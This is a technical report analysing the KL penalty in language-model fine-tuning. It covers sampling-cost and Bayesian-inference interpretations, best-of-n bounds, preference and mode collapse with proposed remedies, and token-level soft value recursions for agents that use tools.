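At β = 1 this is 0.252 + 1.189 = 1.441. Most of the total comes from the second term, the policy's shortfall from the maximum reward. Multiplying by β and rearranging shows that the certainty equivalent is r_max − β log E[N], or 2 − 1.441 = 0.559. So the optimal value of the whole objective tracks the logarithm of search effort, while the KL term alone does not.

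The two numbers can be arbitrarily far apart. If rewards followed a normal distribution exactly, there would be no highest reward, so the sampler would have no valid acceptance rule, even though the divergence would be finite, at σ²/(2β²). An agent that doesn't know the highest reward also has to guess how strict to make the acceptance rule. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) explains that, for language models, a high rejection threshold requires many samples, while a low one introduces bias because the sampler misses part of the target distribution.

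A better exact sampler would not help much. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) cites a proof by Goc and Flamich that any method that examines draws in sequence, returns one it has already examined, and follows the target exactly needs on average at least as many draws as the largest ratio. The paper also shows that KL is again in the exponent if the sampler may be slightly wrong. If no event's probability is off by more than ε, then 2 to the power (KL + 1.53)/ε draws are enough, with KL in bits. This guarantee is useful only when the largest ratio is enormous. For the example at β = 1 and an error of 10%, it gives about half a million draws, while exact sampling takes four.

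Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples from the old policy are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under the new one, such as its mean reward. Each sample is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to that under the old. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that KL averages the logarithms of these ratios, which dampens the influence of rare, very large ones. It gives a case where the estimate has infinite mean squared error even though the KL divergence is finite. But a decision-maker has to produce one good option rather than estimate an average, and the rare, large ratios matter for that.

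KL therefore misstates the amount of search effort by a factor that depends on the rewards, but it is better at ranking policies by effort. Gottwald and Braun prove that lowering β raises the tilted policy's cost under every cost function that meets their requirement. So within one decision problem, a tilted policy with higher KL always takes more search.

### Best-of-n sampling, where someone pays for the search

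Many papers on language models call best-of-n sampling "rejection sampling", as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, but the methods differ. Best-of-n draws a fixed number of responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, while rejection sampling checks each response against a threshold. Rejection sampling is hard to use on long outputs because the ratio between target and proposal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the sampler then rejects nearly everything.

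Best-of-n takes n responses' worth of computation. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which for n = 16 is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. Since n draws can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, the largest log-ratio is at most log n. Mroueh proves bounds for a whole family of divergences, and these bounds approach log n as the divergence approaches the largest log-ratio. Here too, the logarithm of the effort matches the largest log-ratio, and KL is lower by nearly 1 nat.

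The KL formula was stated as an equality until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. However many samples the developer draws, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Once the developer has drawn the better response, further draws take as much computation as before but don't change which response is selected. The formula is accurate when no response is likely to appear twice among the n samples, which is normal for long texts. Mroueh gives conditions under which it is exact, including that the rewards vary continuously.

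Even where the formula holds, a penalty proportional to KL is a poor measure of how many samples this search needs. Moving from 1 to 2 nats takes about 13 additional samples per prompt and moving from 9 to 10 takes about 38,000, but the penalty rises by β both times. A developer who paid a fixed price per sample would pay far more for the tenth nat than for the first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports a best-of-n experiment that went as far as n = 60,000, at about 10 nats.

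### Who pays in fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model does no search of this kind when it answers. It computes each token with the same architecture and number of operations as the reference model, whether its probabilities have moved by 0 nats or by 50. If the penalty stands for a cost, that cost must fall on someone other than the model or arise at a time other than when it answers.

**Training effort.** The developer pays for training, and a longer run usually ends further from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes KL as a resource that optimization consumes, but its measurements don't support a cost proportional to KL. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so each additional nat took fewer steps than the one before. In best-of-n, each additional nat multiplies the number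 of samples needed by about 2.7. The paper also warns against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because a policy can change in ways that add divergence but have nothing to do with the reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

The KL penalty could stand for description length, because information theory interprets KL as the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a stream of random draws from a default distribution. The sender wants the receiver to get a sample from a different distribution, which depends on an input that only the sender sees. The sender can run rejection sampling on the shared draws and transmit the position of the accepted one. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (Hill, Alajaji and colleagues, 2026) constructs a code for that position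 that uses what the receiver already knows about the draws. The code needs at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 2.45 bits on average, where I is the mutual information, which is the divergence of the input-specific distribution from the overall one, averaged over inputs. No code can average fewer than I bits.

The sampler still examines as many draws as before. Search effort is a separate resource from message length, because it depends on the largest ratio, while message length depends mainly on the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. KL is therefore a natural penalty for an agent with a narrow channel between the part that evaluates options and the part that acts.

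Fine-tuning has no such channel. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a phrase that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. The divergence is then at least 13.8 nats for every response, and a sender with only the reference model would have to encode the phrase each time. The network learned the behavior once and stores it in its parameters. The KL divergence between responses does not measure how many bits that storage takes.

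**Stopping early.** The closest match to Ortega and colleagues' interrupted agent is a training run that ends before it converges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* offers some support. It scored the trained policies with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. In runs with different penalties, the gold score depended only on the divergence reached. The penalty made the score level off sooner, and stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence gave the same score. This result may be sensitive to training settings, according to the paper.

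In this account the developer actually runs out of a resource, either budget or patience. The account also helps explain why a trained model can behave as if β were much larger than its nominal value. But interrupting training doesn't explain why the cost should be KL in particular, because the observer's cost C is proportional to the divergence only if training moves along the tilted policies. Gottwald and Braun show that an ideal decision process could follow that path. The unpenalized runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not, since they stayed below the ideal curve of reward against divergence. The account also doesn't cover a developer who sets a penalty and trains to convergence, because that training isn't interrupted.

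The remaining possibility is that the penalty stands for no resource at all and is a cost only in the "as if" sense. Developers' freedom to choose the penalty coefficient β suggests this. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training until the divergence reached a target, so in those runs the target determined the coefficient. Even in the physical version of the theory, the energy needed per unit of information depends on the device. Ortega and Braun note that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information as confining a molecule to one part of a box, but each takes a different amount of energy. For the molecule, a nat takes about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but nobody derives β from that figure.

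An "as if" cost can still be useful. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, defend leaving the causes of bounded rationality out of the model. A researcher can then simulate imperfect traders or drivers with ordinary optimization methods, without identifying the psychological limits at work. Gottwald and Braun also define resources broadly, to include comparisons in a search, samples in a simulation or the data points available for an inference. On this view, β summarizes whatever keeps an agent near its default, and the theory should be judged by its predictions about choices.

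That is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it means the formula no longer explains the agent's choices. If β is estimated from those same choices, calling the penalty a cost of thinking adds nothing to the statement that the agent stayed near its default. It does add something when the cost is measured separately.

### Reaction time as an independent measure

For people and animals, the KL penalty could most obviously stand for time. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) cites W. E. Hick's 1952 experiments, in which average response time rose roughly linearly with the information needed to choose a response, and extends the idea to sequences of decisions. Its simulated agents cross small grids with holes or a cliff edge, and are penalized for choosing differently in a given position than they do on average. The paper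 models reaction time in each position as a baseline plus a constant times the KL divergence there. The agents are slow near the goal, the holes and the cliff, where a wrong step loses a lot of reward, and quick elsewhere. Stronger penalties make them faster overall but lower their returns.

Wu and Sims calculate these reaction times from a formula rather than measuring them, and they set both of its constants arbitrarily, so the simulations can't test whether divergence takes time. They leave that test to future work, which would compute the divergence for each decision a person makes and check whether it predicts how long the decision took. If it did, the information cost would correspond to a duration that an observer can measure without looking at what the person chose.

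A standard language model would fail the same test at the level of single tokens. The time it takes to compute a token doesn't depend on how far its probabilities for that token have moved from the reference model's, so the constant that multiplies the divergence would be zero.

### Options that resemble each other

Evans and colleagues also object to KL itself, because it doesn't account for how similar two options are. Suppose a reference model answers "noon" with probability 0.98, and "12 pm" and "midnight" with probability 0.01 each. A fine-tuned model that always answers "12 pm" has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, and so does one that always answers "midnight", though only "midnight" changes the meaning.

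Evans and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. They motivate it with an experiment in which groups of four people repeatedly decided how many of 40 tokens to contribute to a common pool. Each token contributed returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so keeping everything was the most profitable choice. Contributions drifted down over 20 rounds, but most people changed theirs by fewer than 5 tokens at a time, in either direction. KL doesn't capture this tendency to make small changes, and it becomes infinite whenever someone picks a number to which the default gives no probability. The evidence is preliminary, since Evans and colleagues had to infer each player's policy from past contributions and did not fit a model with the new constraint. Their measure also requires a distance between options, which is easy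 to define for numbers of tokens in the experiment but which a developer would have to invent for paragraphs of text.

Whether the objection matters depends on what the cost stands for. How often a blind sampler hits an option and the length of a message that identifies it both depend only on the option's probability, so similarity is irrelevant to them. Similarity can affect training effort, however, because a network uses the same parameters for all its responses, and an update that favours one wording will often favour its paraphrases too. Moving to "12 pm" may well take less training than moving to "midnight", even when the KL penalty is the same.

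## Reading the penalty as Bayesian inference

The KL term may have a different purpose if nobody expends the effort that its nats are supposed to measure. Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2022 that KL-regularized fine-tuning is Bayesian inference, the revision of a probability distribution in light of evidence. On their account, the KL term ties the revised distribution to the original one, as Bayes' rule requires, and does not represent effort.

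### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. It then rescales the products to sum to 1. The tilted policy has the same form, with the reference model π_ref(y) as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood and π*(y) as the posterior.

A likelihood must be the probability of something. Korbak and colleagues therefore introduce an "optimality" variable O, which is either 0 or 1, and set

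P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward can't be positive. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive, and the posterior is the distribution of texts left after sampling from the reference model and discarding the offensive ones.

Most rewards must first be shifted so that none is positive. In the three-response example at β = 1, subtracting 2 turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. These are the acceptance probabilities of the rejection sampler in the previous section, so running the sampler is the same operation as conditioning on O = 1, and P(O = 1) is the sampler's acceptance rate, 0.237.

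The variable O is a device for deriving the formula. The shift changes P(O = 1) but not the posterior, so P(O = 1) has no meaning of its own. If rewards have no upper limit, as when they are normally distributed, no shift works and O doesn't exist, even though the tilted policy does.

### Training as variational inference

Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that can't be computed exactly. It searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Here the family is the set of policies the network can represent.

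For any policy π that covers the reference model's responses,

log P(O = 1) = log Σ_y π(y) [π_ref(y) P(O = 1 | y) / π(y)]

≥ Σ_y π(y) log [π_ref(y) P(O = 1 | y) / π(y)]

= E_π[r]/β − KL(π || π_ref).

The first line multiplies and divides by π(y). The second uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals the fine-tuning objective divided by β. The identity for J implies that this bound is below log P(O = 1) by KL(π || π*), and training narrows the gap by raising the bound.

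### Whether plain reward maximization collapses

Korbak and colleagues support this reading by arguing that, without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring responses, and that better exploration doesn't prevent this. They concede that a translator or summarizer might need only one good output per input, but answer that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

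This holds at the optimum, but a training run may not reach it. Suppose training changes the log-probability of each response at a rate equal to its reward minus the current mean reward, as idealized natural gradient ascent does. After time t, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)), which is the tilted policy with β = 1/t. An unpenalized run that stops at t = 10 therefore reaches the exact posterior for β = 0.1.

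*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies idealized dynamics, and traces the pressure to collapse to the expected-return objective itself. A KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing it, so developers must tune the penalty carefully. Real networks follow the idealized dynamics only imperfectly. Even so, the calculation suggests that developers can train reasoning models at β = 0 without reducing them to one answer per question because they stop training early enough.

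### Matching a distribution without maximizing a reward

Korbak and colleagues then conclude that the method works because of divergence minimization. They base this on what they call a double dissociation, in which language models degenerate under reinforcement learning without divergence minimization, while divergence minimization works well without reinforcement learning.

Their example of the second kind is generative distributional control (GDC), a 2021 method that first specifies a target distribution p. To ban curse words, GDC sets p to zero for texts that contain them and rescales the reference model's probabilities for the rest. GDC can also require something of the model's output as a whole, for instance that half of its texts mention a woman. The target is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λφ(y)), where φ(y) is 1 for texts that mention a woman and 0 for others, and λ is the number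 that produces the required share.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) argues that a reward for single texts can't express a goal such as having half of all texts mention women. This slightly overstates the limitation, because such a reward can express the goal when combined with the KL penalty. If the reference model mentions women in 20% of its texts, the odds are 1 to 4 and must be multiplied by 4 to reach 50%, so λ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. With the KL penalty, a reward of 1.39β for each text that mentions a woman has its optimum at that 50% share. But a developer must first measure the 20% to work out this reward, and without the penalty the same reward would push the share to 100%.

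GDC trains the policy by minimizing the forward KL, KL(p || π), which averages the log-ratio over the target's responses. KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π || π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. Since developers can't easily sample from p, GDC samples from a policy and corrects with weights. In the simplest version, each response has the weight p(y)/π(y), which gives more influence to responses that the policy produces too rarely.

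Although the weight resembles a reward, training cannot maximize its average over the policy's responses, which is 1 for every policy that covers the target. GDC's gradients are still noisy, as in reinforcement learning. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues subtracted a constant from each weight, a technique also from that field, and found that training became more stable.

To remedy collapse, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome. If each update treats the divisor as fixed, the update is the same as GDC's for a target proportional to the reward.

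GDC shows that a developer can fine-tune a model well without maximizing a reward, but not that divergence minimization explains why the KL penalty works, because plain reward maximization is a limiting case of divergence minimization. As β shrinks to zero, the posterior narrows to the best response, and a model that matches this target perfectly has collapsed to that one response. The choice of target therefore matters more than the fact that training minimizes a divergence from it.

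### Separating the target from the approximation

This objection doesn't affect Korbak and colleagues' other recommendation, that developers treat defining the target and approximating it as separate problems, which they call modelling and inference. A fine-tuned model can then fail because its target was wrong or because training didn't reach the target. Filtering the reference model's outputs and fine-tuning are two ways to approximate the same posterior, so a developer could use filtering to sample from a proposed target and inspect the samples before fine-tuning.

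In principle, the choice of divergence matters only when the network can't represent the target, because otherwise every divergence is smallest at the target itself. Suppose the target is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, but the model has to choose the two words independently. Minimizing the forward KL makes the model cover both cities, so half its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Minimizing the reverse KL prevents these mixed outputs, so the model produces only one of the cities. The minimum is log 2 for both divergences.

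This is why forward KL is commonly called "mass covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", where a mode is a cluster of probable responses. A real language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so it can handle this example. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate the point with simulations in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The two divergences produced the textbook contrast when a bell curve with two adjustable parameters was fitted to a target with several peaks, but a flexible distribution approximated the whole target under either one.

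The choice of divergence still mattered in larger experiments. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) held the target fixed and varied the divergence across thirteen tasks, including writing code that compiles and summarizing without factual errors. Reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference better but with less variety, and forward KL did the opposite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, was often a good compromise. On many targets, training on it even produced a lower forward KL than training on forward KL itself. These differences persisted as the models grew from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The training method therefore affects the model's behaviour even when the target stays the same, so a developer who sees only a loss of variety can't tell whether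 the target or the training method caused it.

### What β means, and what counts as a mistake

Reading the penalty as a cost allows any positive β, because β only sets how heavily the cost counts. But if the reward is a log-likelihood, β should be 1, and any other value gives the evidence the wrong weight. Setting β = 0.1 raises the likelihood, exp(r), to the tenth power. For the offensiveness classifier, this is the probability that a text would pass ten independent checks, although the classifier checked it only once.

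Developers don't choose β this way, and the Bayesian account gives them little help in choosing it. Korbak and colleagues list limited guidance on such settings as one of the account's weaknesses. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that β lacks "a clear meaning".

The two readings also differ on what counts as a mistake. In the three-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy gives the worst response, A, 40% of the time. To a theorist of bounded rationality, this is a real loss, which the agent accepts because it lacks the resources to deliberate further. A Bayesian sees no loss, because the prior favoured A and the evidence against it was weak. The Bayesian must also count a policy that always gives the best response, C, as a worse error than no training, because that policy is 1.55 nats from the posterior and the untrained model is only 0.209 nats away.

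A bounded agent normally stops short of the optimum, because something always interrupts its deliberation. In variational inference, stopping short is a failure, because the computation hasn't finished. This is less clear if training moves along the ideal path, because a run that stops early then gives the exact posterior for weaker evidence. Whether it stopped too early depends on whether the developer's β was right.

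### Whether a reward is evidence

Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on an observation, but nobody observes that O = 1. In Korbak and colleagues' account, the evidence is an assumption that the model is optimal with respect to the reward. The developer is more like an editor who prints only the polite letters. The printed letters exactly follow the distribution of letters conditional on politeness, but the editor learns nothing about the letters by deciding to print only those.

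Human comparisons are observations of people's preferences, and they enter through the reward. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. A thousand more comparisons would make this estimate more precise but not larger, so the posterior odds between the two responses would barely change. If each comparison were instead evidence for one response over the other, the posterior would keep concentrating as comparisons accumulated. In fine-tuning, the developer can concentrate the posterior without new information by lowering β.

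Korbak interprets the evidence more broadly in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). In his view, each stage of training conditions the model on further evidence about human preferences, and the posterior from one stage serves as the prior for the next. He adds that internet text already contains much information about what people want. This is some reason to trust the prior, but a text's frequency on the internet is still a poor guide to its quality as an answer.

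In an online discussion of the 2022 paper, one reader objected that a good decision-maker should pick the output that looks best, without randomizing. On this view, a developer who wants ten different answers should reward variety, and staying close to web text is only a stopgap. Another reader replied that the Bayesian reading suits a model viewed as a predictor. Feedback then extracts a particular conditional distribution from what the model has learned about text, so there is a principled reason to stay close to the original distribution.

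The reply is convincing for rewards such as the offensiveness score at β = 1, where training conditions on a property that a text can have. It is less convincing for a preference score at β = 0.1, because it is hard to name the property that training conditions on. Random tool outputs are a further complication, since the model can't choose them. A developer who wants an agent that acts well, rather than a predictor, also has no obvious reason to want a posterior.

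### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety. The optimal policy can still produce every response the original model could, but it may give some of them very low probability.

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, and raters prefer one of them 60:40. If the reward keeps its Bradley–Terry scale, the optimal policy at β = 1 also splits 60:40. The split is 69:31 at β = 0.5, 88:12 at β = 0.2, and about 98:2 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns a mild majority preference into near-unanimity, even when the reward is accurate and training works perfectly.

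Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They wanted the policy's probabilities to match the raters' preferences, and showed that the KL-regularized optimum does so in general only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. Suppose the reference model gives the first of two responses a probability of 90%, but raters prefer it only 30% of the time. A policy that matched the raters would give it 30%. The optimal policy gives it 79% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 0.1.

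Replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family doesn't remove the bias, because the optimal policy still depends on the reference model's odds. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, since the training target is still biased.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that this is partly because the responses differ in length. A text's probability is a product over its tokens, so it shrinks as the text grows. This also makes the measurement hard to interpret, because a long answer and a short one can express the same opinion. Lopsided odds between two texts therefore needn't mean that the model gives a point of view little probability.

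To fix this, they dropped the reference model and rewarded entropy instead, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior with β = 1. In theory this matched preferences, but it ruined the prose of the smaller model, OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, was 2,344, compared with 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. A uniform prior gives every string the same probability, and there are vastly more meaningless strings than sensible ones.

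Xiao and colleagues then restricted the entropy reward to responses with reasonably high probability under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The experiment separates the prior's role in excluding nonsense, which every developer wants, from its role in setting the odds between sensible answers, which a developer may not want.

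GX-Chen and colleagues generalized the criticism, arguing that under common settings the objective itself specifies a distribution with little variety, so successful training should produce collapse. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as another that had the same probability under the reference model.

When two good responses differ in both reward and reference probability, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely: the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. In one simulation, the rewards were 0.75 and 1.0 and the log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, so β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the optimal odds in favour of the higher reward would be about ten billion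 to one.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse has a second cause. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. Across several values of β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

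The theory explains only part of this result. The target keeps the original odds, so it favors a single answer only if the original model almost always gave that answer. It can't explain a run that settles on 2. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute such losses to the optimization process.

A small calculation brings the two explanations closer. If the reference model were evenly split between two answers, dropping one entirely would add log 2 = 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.01, this would raise the penalty by 0.007, against a reward of 1. The optimum keeps both answers, but dropping one barely lowers the objective. Chance variation in the sampled answers could therefore move the policy toward one answer, and the penalty would do little to reverse it.

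GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, changes the reward. It picks the good response with the highest probability under the reference model, then gives every other good response a bonus of β times the difference between that response's reference log-probability and its own. All good responses are then equally likely under the optimal policy. In many runs of the integer task, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

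MARA also helped when Qwen3-1.7B was trained to answer creative prompts. With the better version of MARA, the model gave an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per test question, compared with 3.96 under GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 4.01 before training. But it still scored below the original model on a measure of variety in meaning, at 0.193 against 0.220. In Bayesian terms, MARA's bonus is a likelihood designed to cancel the prior among good answers. Bayesian updating provides no reason to design a likelihood this way, though doing so fits Korbak and colleagues' advice to choose the target deliberately.

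**Reversing the penalty.** Some developers have penalized KL(π_ref || π) instead of KL(π || π_ref), hoping to keep more variety. This differs from GDC, which reverses the divergence from the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under the reversed penalty is β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.331, 0.225 and 0.444, compared with 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211 under the usual penalty. Although the reversed penalty is supposed to be mass-covering, it puts more than twice as much probability on C, the best response. Like the usual penalty, it leaves the odds between equally rewarded responses unchanged from the reference model.

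More variety isn't always useful, either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the usual and reversed KL penalties while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and the usual one worked better. According to the paper, the reversed penalty probably kept the policy more random than mathematical reasoning requires.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still uses the older explanation of collapse, attributing the loss of variety to the reverse KL's mode-seeking. It regards the forward KL to the target as the ideal, but using that would require samples from the target. Its method instead samples a group of responses from the current policy, computes what their relative probabilities should be given their rewards, and trains the policy to match. This can correct the balance among these responses, but it does not directly train the policy toward a response it never samples.

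*SAGE* (2026) argues that pass-or-fail rewards with a KL penalty concentrate probability on reasoning that the reference model already favours, and neglect rare solutions that are also correct. The optimum keeps the reference model's odds between correct solutions, so any added concentration among them must come from training. *SAGE* is right about the neglect, because the objective does nothing to make rare correct solutions more likely relative to common ones.

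Rewarding variety directly has had some success. In one of Nicolicioiu and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph in which several routes led to the goal, each through a different kind of concept, such as birds or fruits. Models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty explored relatively few kinds of route. Models explored substantially more kinds when they received a bonus for using different concepts from the other attempts at the same problem.

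*MaD-RL* (2026) goes further and rewards a model for matching the answer frequencies in its samples to a known distribution. In both methods, the reward for a response depends on what else the policy produces, so the factor exp(r/β) changes as the policy changes and can't serve as a fixed likelihood for updating the reference model.

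## Decisions made token by token and with tools

So far, this report has treated a whole response as one choice. A language model actually chooses one token at a time, and an agent's session also contains text the model didn't choose, such as search results or program output. The one-step formula still gives the right policy when the model writes every token, but the cost reading and a literal Bayesian reading give different policies when some of the text is random and comes from outside the model.

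### Divergence adds up over tokens

Let s stand for the prompt plus everything that follows it so far, and let π(a|s) be the probability of the next token a. The probability of a response is the product of these probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)].

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. For a given s_t, the average of the t-th term is the divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Therefore

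KL(π || π_ref) = E_π [ Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) || π_ref(·|s_t)) ].

The expectation runs over the trained policy's own prefixes. A large disagreement after a prefix that this policy never writes adds nothing.

At 0.01 nats per token, a session of 10,000 tokens ends up 100 nats from the reference model, although hardly any single token would look unusual. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the individual actions of agents trained by reinforcement learning remained plausible under the base model. According to the paper, this partly explains why the trained model's single steps don't consistently beat the base model's, so the paper also sums the log-ratio over each complete session.

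### The soft value of an unfinished response

The best next token depends on what can follow it, so the calculation starts at the end. At the last token nothing remains to be planned, and the problem is the one-step problem, with the tilted policy as its solution and the certainty equivalent as its value. Call that value V(s). One token earlier, choosing a leads to the longer prefix sa, which is worth V(sa) if the model continues optimally. This is again a one-step problem, with V(sa) added to any reward r(s,a) that arrives immediately. Working back to the prompt gives

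Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa),

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β).

V is called the soft value because the second line computes a soft maximum, which lies between the reference model's average and the true maximum. Ortega and colleagues obtain the same recursion for decision trees, where V is the certainty equivalent of the rest of the tree.

When the only reward r comes at the end, the recursion simplifies to V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over the reference model's completions from s. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) relies on this fact. The optimal policy is a function of these values, so in principle a developer could estimate the optimal next-token probabilities by sampling completions from the reference model.

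Suppose a response has two tokens. The reference model first writes A or B and then "heads" or "tails", with probability 0.5 for each option at each step. The reward is 2 for A followed by heads, 0 for A followed by tails, and 1 for B followed by either. Let β = 1.

After A, the soft value is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.434, and after B it is 1. The optimal policy therefore chooses A first with probability e^1.434 / (e^1.434 + e) = 0.607. After A, it writes heads with probability 0.881. The product of these two probabilities is 0.534, which matches the one-step formula for the whole response, 0.25e²/3.456. The certainty equivalent at the prompt is log 3.456 = 1.240.

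Tilting each token's probabilities by its immediate reward gives a different policy. The first token has no immediate reward, so its probabilities stay at 50:50, and only the second token's change. This policy's objective is 1.217, which is 0.023 below the optimum.

A more sensible shortcut is to tilt by the advantage, which is how much a token raises the expected reward if the old policy finishes the response. This fails here too, because under the reference model both A and B earn 1 on average. A is worth more only because the model can favour heads afterwards. Zhang uses advantages in the token-level version of his regression method and shows that the resulting token probabilities multiply to the tilted policy only if the logarithms of the local normalizers have the same sum along every response. The example violates this condition, because the normalizer for the second token is 1.543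 after A and 1 after B. Fitting soft values instead of advantages recovers the tilted policy.

An agent's action is typically a command of many tokens. We can treat each token or the whole command as one decision, and the choice doesn't matter as long as the model writes the whole command. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) proves that updating soft values token by token is consistent with updating them once per command.

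### What a token's log-ratio measures

Rearranging the formula for π* gives β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s). In the example, this difference is 0.194 for A and 0.566 for heads after A. These add up to 0.760, the response's reward of 2 minus the certainty equivalent of 1.240, because the intermediate soft values cancel. DPO's comparison of complete responses therefore remains valid. *From r to Q* (2024) concludes that a language model always encodes the optimal soft Q-values for some token-level reward.

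However, the log-ratios don't determine that reward token by token. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single policy is optimal for a family of step-by-step rewards, which differ in how they assign credit to earlier and later steps. In a one-step problem, the unknown term is constant for each prompt, so it cancels when responses to that prompt are compared. With several steps, it varies with the prefix and may not cancel.

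This matters when people compare unfinished responses. Kim and colleagues argue that raters judge a piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue. The researchers therefore score a step by its log-ratio minus a correction for how far the policy that finishes the response is from the optimal one. If the reference model finishes, A scores 0.194 − 0.434 = −0.240 and B also scores −0.240. They should tie, because both then earn an average reward of 1. If the optimal policy finishes, the correction is zero and A leads by 0.434.

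### When chance chooses

Now let A call a tool that tosses a fair coin. The rewards are as before, but the tool writes "heads" or "tails", and training can't change its probabilities.

The probability of a session then includes a factor for each tool output. This factor is the same under the trained policy and the reference model, so it cancels from the log-ratio, and the divergence is a sum over the model's own tokens. In practice, developers should leave the tool's tokens out when they compute the policy's likelihood, as Zhang points out. At a chance event, the model has nothing to choose and incurs no penalty, so the value is a plain average:

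V(s) = Σ_o p(o|s) V(so),

where p(o|s) is the probability of tool output o. The full rule is a soft maximum at the model's choices and an ordinary expectation at chance events.

With the coin, A is worth 1 and so is B. The optimal policy stays at 50:50, and the objective is 1.

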